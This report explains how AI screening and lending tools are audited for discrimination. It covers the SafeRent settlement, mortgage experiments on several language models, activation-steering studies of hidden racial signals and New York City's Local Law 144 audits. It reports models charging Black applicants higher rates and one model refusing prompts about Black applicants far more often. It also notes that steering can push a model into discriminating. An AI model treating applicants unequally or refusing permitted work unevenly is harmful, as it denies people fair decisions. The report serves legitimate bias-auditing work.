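In tenant screening, Nigerian Pidgin received the most severe penalty only on negative words, although Abdullah and Orji conclude that it was penalized most overall. Pidgin made "corrupt" and "lazy" about two-thirds more probable, but it also raised the probability of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable". The net penalty, which is the change in negative words minus the change in positive ones, was 0.251 for African American English and 0.083 for Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English, so the models did not penalize everything Nigerian.

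These effects are hard to separate from the models' general sensitivity to wording. Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial statements, such as liking red or liking blue, and found that the dialect effects were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of those changes. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. The study is a good reason to test for dialect effects in products that read messages, but it can't be used to estimate how many people such a product would reject, because the models made no decisions about tenants.

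### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Renters with housing vouchers sued the screening company SafeRent in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022. SafeRent's score used information such as credit history and debts unrelated to rent, according to techyes' *Ai landlord tool saferent low income tenants discrimination settlement* (2024). The score did not take vouchers into account, and landlords could not adjust it to do so. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, says public housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord.

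For a $1,500 apartment, the housing authority would pay about $1,095 and the tenant $405. A score that ignores the voucher treats a voucher holder the same as someone who must pay the full $1,500. The plaintiffs claimed that this had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. They also sued under Massachusetts law, which protects people who receive rental assistance.

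SafeRent argued that it was not responsible because landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the discrimination claims on that ground. The case was a private class action, though some web pages describe it as a Justice Department case. The department only filed a statement of interest supporting the plaintiffs' argument that SafeRent could be liable, as ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports.

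The parties settled for $2.275 million, and Judge Kelley gave final approval on November 20, 2024. One of the classes covered voucher holders whom landlords in Massachusetts had turned down since May 25, 2021, because of their SafeRent Score (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes*, 2024).

For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. A landlord who asks for a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024). If SafeRent develops a new screening score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it (Fortune, 2024).

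Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the score had an unlawful disparate impact. The terms also do little for Black and Hispanic renters without vouchers, whom SafeRent can still score on their credit history.

### Why a name swap would have missed the harm

An auditor who sent SafeRent two files that were identical except for the names would probably have found no difference, because the alleged harm came from the financial records. In August 2021, the median credit score was 727 for White people, 667 for Hispanic people and 627 for Black people, according to guidance from the federal housing department, HUD (2024). More than half of White households had scores above 700, compared with 21% of Black households.

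If a landlord required a score above 700 and the applicants resembled these households, the impact ratio for Black applicants would be less than $0.21/0.50 = 0.42$, about half the four-fifths threshold. But every matched pair would get the same decision, so the callback gap would be zero.

Changing voucher status instead of the name would not have revealed a gap either, because the score ignored vouchers. The plaintiffs' complaint was that the voucher made no difference, but an auditor looking for unequal treatment might have counted this as a pass. For some details, the auditor has to decide before testing how a sound score should respond.

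### The 2024 guidance on tenant screening

HUD's April 2024 guidance says landlords remain responsible for decisions they outsource, and that a screening company can be liable if it plays a substantial role in the decision, for example by supplying a score. Two courts had already accepted the argument that a screening company can be liable, both at an early stage of cases against SafeRent, one of them under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. In the CoreLogic case, the judge later found that the plaintiff had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

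Credit scores predict whether a borrower will default on a loan, but HUD knew of no studies showing that they predict a successful tenancy. In the guidance, HUD suggested ignoring them for voucher holders. It also said that an eviction case the tenant won is irrelevant and that searches should match more than a name. Records of people with similar names are more often mixed up when the surname is common among Hispanic, Asian or Black people.

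For complex models, HUD recommended checking the inputs for proxies and the outputs for unjustified differences between groups. It also recommended that screening companies compare error rates and the quality of the underlying records. These checks are useful to auditors whatever their legal status.

It is unclear whether HUD still follows its tenant-screening guidance. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) withdrew eight documents, including guidance on housing advertisements issued the same day as the tenant-screening guidance. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists another 13 from July. The tenant-screening guidance is on neither list, but federal agencies have taken some guidance offline without formally withdrawing it, according to the Legal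 Defense Fund's *Policy Watch*.

The guidance was never binding, so its withdrawal would not change the Fair Housing Act or the ruling in *SafeRent*. HUD's proposal to rescind its rule on discriminatory effects matters more.

### A design for a rental audit

A rental audit should vary the applicant's records as well as the name. One workable design starts with 40 base profiles, from weak to strong, and gives each one 20 names, five for each combination of two races and two sexes. Each version appears with and without a voucher that pays 73% of the rent. It also appears with one of four records: a credit score of 727 and no evictions, a credit score of 627 and no evictions, an eviction case the tenant won, or an eviction for unpaid rent. The last two keep the credit score of 727. The total is

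$$40 \times 20 \times 2 \times 4 = 6{,}400 \text{ applications}$$

Before running the test, the auditor writes down what should happen:

| Change | Expected response | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Different name, same file | None | Possible disparate treatment |
| Voucher added to a file with weak credit | Higher approval rate | The screener may be ignoring the voucher, as in *SafeRent* |
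| Eviction case that the tenant won | None | The screener penalizes being sued |
| Eviction for unpaid rent | Lower approval rate, by the same amount for every group | The same record costs some groups more |

To check the last row, the auditor compares the callback gap among applicants with the eviction to the gap among those with a clean record:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{eviction}} - \Delta_{\text{clean}}$$

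Suppose the model approves 80% of White and 79% of Black applicants with clean records, but 60% and 52% of those with an eviction. The gap grows from 1 point to 8, so $I$, the increase in the gap, is 7 points. An eviction lowers the approval rate by 20 points for White applicants and 27 points for Black applicants. If the pairs are split equally between the two records, the standard error of $I$ is about twice that of the overall gap, so measuring $I$ as precisely as the overall gap takes about four times as many applications.

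The approval rates can also give a rough estimate of disparate impact. If $a_r$ is the approval rate for record $r$, and $p_{g,r}$ is the share of group $g$'s real applicants who have that record, the group's expected selection rate is

$$S_g = \sum_r p_{g,r}\,a_r$$

The shares should come from the landlord's or screening company's own applicants, because national figures include many people who own their homes. Vouchers and other relevant details also need to be part of $r$. The auditor can then calculate the impact ratio even if the model treats every name alike.

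An outsider can run the name and record tests on a language model by typing the records into the prompt. Testing a complete screening product requires the vendor's help. The vendor can load invented records into a test database, including an eviction belonging to someone with a name similar to the applicant's but a different date of birth. If that eviction appears in the applicant's report, the record search is at fault, and changing the model's instructions is unlikely to fix it.

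## What audits of loan decisions and written narratives have found

US mortgage lenders disclose data on the applications they receive, so an auditor of loan decisions can start from real applications instead of inventing them. The wording of a borrower's written narrative, such as a business plan or a complaint to a bank, can also affect a model's decision.

### A mortgage experiment on eight models

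Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 mortgage applications from 2022. The public data leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application three of them in turn: 640, 715 and 790. They also labeled the applicant Black or White, which made 6,000 prompts. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. They estimated the gap with a regression:

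$$y_{im} = \beta_{C}\,\text{CreditScore}_{im} + \beta_B\,\text{Black}_{im} + \phi_i + u_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is the model's answer to version $m$ of application $i$, and $u_{im}$ is leftover noise. $\phi_i$ is a separate constant for each application, so $\beta_B$ measures only differences between versions of the same application.

GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of White applicants and 87% of Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were larger for weaker files. A second regression, which lets the gap vary with the credit score, implies these values:

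| Credit score | Approval gap (points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14.4 | 0.49 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| 790 | 2.6 | 0.21 |

On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 would pay 5.88% interest instead of 5.41%, or about $35,700 more over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also compare the effect of being labeled Black on loan approval to that of losing about 120 points of credit score. This figure can make the disparity seem larger than it was, because credit score had little effect on approvals in this experiment. The model approved well over 90% of White applicants even at a score of 640. For interest rates, which depended heavily on credit score, the equivalent loss is about 30 points.

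The researchers repeated the test on seven other models available in April 2024. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by 0.07 to 0.47 points. The approval gaps varied much more. GPT-4 had none, while the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.57, which is below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-4 Turbo's ratio was 0.91.

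Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even though the researchers tried each prompt up to ten times. An auditor who drops refusals would miss this difference. In a real system, applicants whose prompts went unanswered might wait longer or go to a different reviewer.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt, so they also tested indirect signals on GPT-4 Turbo. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Placing the applicant in the city with the state's largest share of Black residents, rather than the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points but had no clear effect on approvals. The city result is harder to interpret because a city can also suggest local property values.

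*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* provides a rough comparison with real lenders. It found denial gaps of 1 to 2 percentage points after accounting for observable risk, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of these gaps. GPT-4 Turbo's gap is about the same size when names signal race, but several times larger when race is labeled explicitly.

### The instruction to use no bias

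Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. When the sentence instead told the model to comply with lending laws, it removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the instruction only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with the explicit label. A name may be harder for a model to ignore than a line that says "Race: Black". In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, similar instructions did not prevent large gaps once the prompt described a real company. The interest-rate result also shows why an auditor should check every output, because a lender that looked only at approvals would have concluded that the instruction had solved the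 problem.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the higher interest rates also had no business justification, because Black and White borrowers fell behind on their payments about equally often in a separate sample of 1,000 real loans. That sample is too small to establish that they did so equally often, since the estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points and the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 9. The sample does show that stating the borrower's race affected the model's interest rates. When the prompt left out race, the rates for Black borrowers were not significantly higher after the analysis accounted for credit risk, but they were 0.43 points higher when the prompt gave the borrower's true race.

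### Loan decisions by newer models

The models in that experiment are more than two years old, and later audits have not found the same penalty. In Chupilkin's loan test, 18 recent models rated Black borrowers slightly higher on average, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant name effects in lending after correcting for multiple comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 percentage points more often, and QwQ-32B approved those with minority-sounding names 2.2 points more often. Five of the seven models favored women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. These audits used different files and prompts, so comparing them can't establish what changed, but a lender should no longer assume that any gap will disadvantage Black borrowers.

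Names can also affect how a model reads an applicant's documents. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) added deposits from named people to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

Part of this difference may be reasonable. A name in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script on a US bank statement is some evidence that the money came from abroad, and the models flagged 92.4% of such names. But they also flagged 46.4% of Spanish and French names, and 52.9% of the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names after the researchers rewrote them in Latin letters, though many people with such names live in the United States. Results varied by model, and GPT-5.5 flagged no personal names in Latin letters.

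The experiment used only ten personal names per language, and the mortgage software company Tidalwave helped fund it. It also did not test loan decisions. A wrong flag might only mean some extra paperwork for an applicant, but an audit of approvals would not count that burden.

### Equal decisions with a racial signal inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, asked whether a model that treats applicants equally still distinguishes between them internally. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage files. The files in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typically Black in one and typically White in the other.

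The model approved 27.27% of the White-named files and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points, which excludes a gap as large as the 1.3 points that names produced in GPT-4 Turbo. The model's confidence in its decisions, which can reveal a weaker preference, didn't differ by race either. But Tripathy and Buckmann did not ask for interest rates, where all eight of the older models had shown a gap.

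They then looked inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which carries information forward to the next layer. For each pair, Tripathy and Buckmann took the hidden states at the point where the model was about to answer. They subtracted the White-named version from the Black-named one and averaged the differences over all $N$ pairs. For layer $l$, the result is

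$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. These raw lengths overstate the growth because the hidden states also grow. The difference was about 1% of the hidden state's size both at layer 24 and near its peak at layer 46. Still, pairs of names associated with the same race produced a much smaller difference, so the model was responding to more than a change of name.

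To see whether this signal could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering. This means adding a chosen list of numbers to the hidden state while the model is working. The text of the file stays the same, but the later layers receive an altered version of what the earlier layers computed. The formula is

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

where $d$ is 1 to push the file toward the Black-named average and −1 to push it toward the White-named one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

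In a sample of 100 pairs, the model approved 32 of the White-named files. When the researchers shifted its internal representations of these 32 files toward the Black-named average in layers 18 to 24, at a strength of 40, nearly all the approvals became denials. Shifting the representations of denied Black-named files in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Adding the signal from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed all 32 approvals, so the later layers still carried information that could change a decision.

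Two other open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, also made equal decisions while their internal racial signal grew. Llama 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers under steering, so it provided no useful test. In Qwen2.5, steering worked best on Black-named files, so the one-sided effect in Gemma does not hold for all models.

The main reason for caution is the strength of the steering. A strength of 1 adds roughly the average difference between a Black-named and a White-named file. At a strength of 40, the added numbers are about 40% as large as the hidden state itself, far more than an ordinary name would add. Steering that strong might disrupt the model in ways unrelated to race. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with differences between names of the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller, so multiplying them by the same strength steers the model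 less. Scaling both kinds of difference to the same length would be a stricter test.

Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone who deliberately tried to make the model discriminate against Black-named applicants could succeed.

### Whether a suppressed signal counts as bias

Inferring race from a name is not disparate treatment under the ordinary legal test if the inference doesn't affect the decision, and changing the name almost never changed the decision. A loan officer who notices that a name is typically Black but judges the file on its numbers hasn't discriminated. Models can also use what a name suggests for legitimate tasks, such as translating a novel or answering a question about naming customs.

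Tripathy and Buckmann worry that equal decisions may depend on the model continuing to suppress the signal. A new prompt, further training or a model update could weaken that suppression, and an audit of the old version would not detect this. Adding employer details to hiring prompts, as Karvonen and Marks did, is a realistic example of such a change.

Calling the suppressed signal a risk is probably clearer than calling it a bias. Most models that understand names will contain some racial information, so finding it does little to show which product is dangerous. Steering, which artificially alters a model's hidden states, shows that the information could change decisions, but not which real prompts would have the same effect. Auditors can find that out directly by testing more prompts, which also works on closed models whose hidden states they can't see.

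Internal tests are more useful when the outputs already differ, because they can help locate the cause. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) steered models in the opposite direction and reduced racial disparities by 33% on average.

### Complaints rewritten in 36 styles

Free text can still contain clues about the writer after an auditor removes the name. Priest tested this on complaints that customers had sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks and other financial companies. The models decided whether each complaint called for no remedy, a correction such as fixing a record, or money.

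Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The main test used 1,000 complaints and 72,000 rewritten versions. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then chose the remedies.

Versions written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people got slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini. Only 8.6% of versions got money from that model, so those in high-school styles received it about 5% less often than those in college styles.

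Individual complaints fared worse. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev. To put the 6.3% in context, GPT-5-mini awarded money to 11.4% of versions. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, the chance that two versions would differ is

$$2 \times 0.114 \times 0.886 \approx 20\%$$

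GPT-5-mini's decisions were almost a third as inconsistent as a lottery. The model gave the same answer to all 36 versions of 77% of the complaints. Among the remaining complaints, more than a quarter of pairs of versions got different answers.

Very little of this instability came from the social groups that the styles represented. For Jev, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, while nearly half came from which model had done the rewriting. A person whose complaint fails because of an unlucky phrase has still lost money, but that problem needs a different remedy from group bias. For example, rewriting everything in one standard style reduced some group gaps without making individual decisions clearly more stable.

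Changes to the facts during rewriting probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. Two other models checked a sample of versions from 40 complaints, and one found important changes in 3.3% of them while the other found them in 11.7%. After Priest removed the flagged versions, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money still disagreed 94% as often as before. The models also responded strongly to facts that should matter, such as a documented bank error. A more serious limitation is that the styles are a language model's imitations of how people write, such as an older rural person. Real people's writing may produce larger or smaller gaps, and Priest did not vary race, sex or dialect.

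### Loan requests in the applicant's own words

Writing style affected some models' loan decisions, although the income and debts in a loan file should make style matter less than in a complaint. Arcuschin and colleagues had a model suggest details that might influence decisions on their synthetic loan applications, write versions with and without each detail, and compare the approvals. Two Gemma 3 models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than less formal ones. Signs of good English raised approval rates by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models. The effect of English matters legally because weak English can be a proxy for national origin, a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

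These gaps are larger than those in the complaints, but they come from comparing formal with informal wording directly, while Priest compared whole social groups whose styles overlap. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that models don't mention, so they left out any detail that a model often cited in its reasoning. A model that openly marked down informal writing would therefore appear as a blank in their results rather than as biased.

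There is less evidence on loan requests that depend mainly on a story. Lukk's appeals resemble crowdfunding requests, but they asked for aid instead of credit, and he changed only the names. None of these audits used small-business loan requests. Style could matter more there, since a new business has few accounts to show and the decision may depend heavily on the owner's plan.

### What the three designs can detect

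| Design | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues: change the race label, name or city in a fixed file | Unequal approvals or prices, and how they vary with credit quality | Effects of writing style |
| Tripathy and Buckmann: change the name, then compare and steer hidden states | Unequal decisions, and racial information that the model holds without acting on it | Unequal prices; whether a realistic prompt would release the signal |
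| Priest: rewrite the same text in many styles | Small group gaps, and individual decisions that depend on wording | Race and sex effects; differences between real writers |

All three keep the applicant's circumstances fixed, so none can detect the disparate impact of a strict credit-score cut-off, just as a name swap in the rental example could not.

For small-business requests, an auditor could combine the first and third designs. The auditor would take 200 requests and have each written twice in a plain style and twice in a polished one, keeping the financial details the same, then put matched names on all four versions. Comparing versions in the same style would show how often rewording alone changes the decision, and comparing plain with polished versions would show how much style adds to that.

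Suppose two versions of the same narrative get different decisions 5% of the time when they share a style and 6% of the time when their styles differ. Most of the disagreement then comes from rewording alone, and teaching applicants to write more formally would do little to prevent it. The auditor still has to check the direction of the changes, because even a difference of one percentage point could consistently favor applicants who write more formally.

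## Carrying out a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit must follow the city's method, whereas researchers chose their own methods in most of the audits described so far. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. The required audit is normally an outcome audit, not a correspondence test.

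### Whether the law covers the tool

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. A language model that rates résumés does this. A parser that only converts a résumé from PDF to text does not, but one that also tags the applicant with skills probably does. Summaries are harder to classify. A plain summary of an applicant's career is not a score, but one that ends by recommending an interview looks like a recommendation.

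The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rule, it does so if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Suppose three employers use the same model. The first rejects everyone who scores below 80, so the law applies. The second gives the score a weight of 40% and experience and references 30% each, so the law also applies. The third gives the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule people.

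*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this test because the same software can screen an applicant at two employers while the law protects the applicant at only one. Each employer also decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software. An auditor can check that decision against the employer's records. If recruiters interview 98% of the people the model recommends and 1% of the rest, it is hard to believe that the model's score is only one factor among several.

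The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to a city office, and employment agencies located in the city. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, it does not apply when an employer searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. A model could pass over most women at that stage without affecting the audit.

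### The auditor and the data

An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can arrange the audit and collect the data, but the employer is responsible for making sure the audit happens.

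The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. The data can come from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. An employer can leave out a period or region if the published summary discloses the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

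Test data are allowed only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term DCWP has not defined. DCWP has also set no requirements for the test data itself. A set of matched applications would presumably qualify, but auditors have also used much weaker data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, found that at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which provides no information about the tool.

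Auditors may not infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, such as a name. They leave applicants of unknown race or sex out of the calculations and report how many there were.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The auditor uses the categories on a federal reporting form, the EEO-1: two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. That makes up to 23 impact ratios for a simple tool. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 600 White applicants and 150 of 400 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

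$$\frac{150/400}{300/600} = \frac{37.5\%}{50\%} = 0.75$$

The auditor then repeats the calculation by sex and by race and sex together. With invented numbers for men and women, the results could be:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 222 | 44.4% | 0.97 |
| Women | 500 | 228 | 45.6% | 1.00 |
| White | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 150 | 37.5% | 0.75 |
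| White men | 300 | 156 | 52% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 144 | 48% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Black men | 200 | 66 | 33% | 0.63 |

The comparison by sex looks almost perfect, but Black men advance at less than two-thirds the rate of White men.

The rule does not require a measure of uncertainty, though nothing stops an auditor from adding one. With selection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio $R$ comes from

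$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1} + \frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}}$$

For the Black–White comparison, this gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.87. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.47 to 1.20, so the same ratio of 0.75 would be compatible with no disparity.

Small groups are the hardest to audit. In one of DCWP's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.789. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain the omission and still publish the group's numbers. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

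A small group can also distort every other group's ratio if it happens to have the highest selection rate. If 12 people each have a 50% chance of advancing, at least nine will advance about 7% of the time. If nine advance, the group's rate is 75%, and every group with a rate of 50% gets a ratio of 0.67.

Checking that the tables agree with each other can reveal errors. In the same DCWP example, 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants advance in the table by race, but 172 of 395 advance in the table by race and sex. The second set of figures matches the totals for men and women, and using them lowers the Hispanic ratio from 0.97 to 0.84. Published audits contain similar mistakes. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the counts beside them, and 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the most selected group is the benchmark.

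As the comparison of GPT-3.5 with human employers showed, an impact ratio depends on the selection rate as well as the callback gap. If $S$ is the higher group's selection rate and $\Delta$ is the gap, the ratio is $1 - \Delta/S$. The gap of 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 would mean

$$\frac{50 - 2.12}{50} = 0.96 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{8 - 2.12}{8} = 0.74$$

depending on whether the employer advances 50% or 8% of the favored group. The ratio falls below 0.8 once that rate is under 10.6%. At the other extreme, a tool that advances 90% of one group and 72% of another has a ratio of exactly 0.80, even though it rejects the second group almost three times as often.

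### Tools that give scores

If a tool scores applicants but doesn't select any, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If 312 of the 600 White applicants and 188 of the 400 Black applicants score above the median, the rates are 52% and 47%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90.

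The published ratio may be a poor guide to who gets an interview, because it is based on the median score and few employers interview half their applicants. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an employer that interviews the top 10% will select about 10.9% of White and 8.7% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If it interviews the top 2%, the ratio will be about 0.74. The published ratio would be 0.90 in both cases. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report disparities at other scores, and an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should include the disparity there.

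### Publication, notices and penalties

The employer must post the date it began using the tool, the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, the rates and the ratios. It must post these in the employment section of its website, or behind a clearly labeled link there, and keep them up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

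Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and DCWP states that the law requires no specific action if an audit suggests a disparate impact. DCWP's example of an audit of "culture fit" scores includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The city's rule does not mention the four-fifths rule. It has its own formula, so the federal government's retreat from disparate impact does not change the calculation.

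Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published impact ratio of 0.63 could help a claimant sue under them. DCWP itself handles only missing audits and notices, and it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, and it need not mention a particular job. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, if one is available. DCWP's rule does not require employers to offer an alternative, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this provision as a right to "opt out". Candidates can also ask what data the tool collects,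 where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

An employer can be fined at most $500 the first time it breaks the law, and from $500 to $1,500 each time after that. Each day of use without an audit is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool every day for a year could cost up to $546,500. Missed notices are separate violations. According to Wright and colleagues, it is unclear whether the city would count violations by system, applicant or job posting. If it counted by applicant, 1,000 missed notices could cost nearly $1.5 million.

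In July 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rule, still listed the version that took effect on July 5, 2023, although some secondary websites report that the city amended these rules in June 2026. The confusion may come from final rules on sick leave that DCWP issued on June 23, 2026, as Epstein Becker Green reported. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees but does not set new audit requirements.

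### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

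These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may send notices by email only after someone applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law. When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

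The low numbers are still suspicious. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. These are the impressions of a small group, some of whom sell audits, but clients have an obvious incentive to hide a bad result, because the published ratio would be evidence in a lawsuit, which can cost far more than the city's penalties.

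If employers withhold audits with bad results, the published ones will look too good. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between these results is smaller than it looks because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have at least one low ratio about 42% of the time. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results by race or by race and sex, a non-White group had less than four-fifths of a White group's rate.

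Employers also fail to keep their audits up to date or complete. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. In 86% of audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarize it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consulting firm that conducts these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving audit quality,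 auditor independence, data and public posting. The violations are unconfirmed and may not each involve a different company, but the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline judgments.

DCWP had mostly ignored its own enforcement workbook and had rarely asked the city's technology office for help. It waited for complaints and received few. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP also asks people who complain to name the tool, but someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know its name. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers are following the law.

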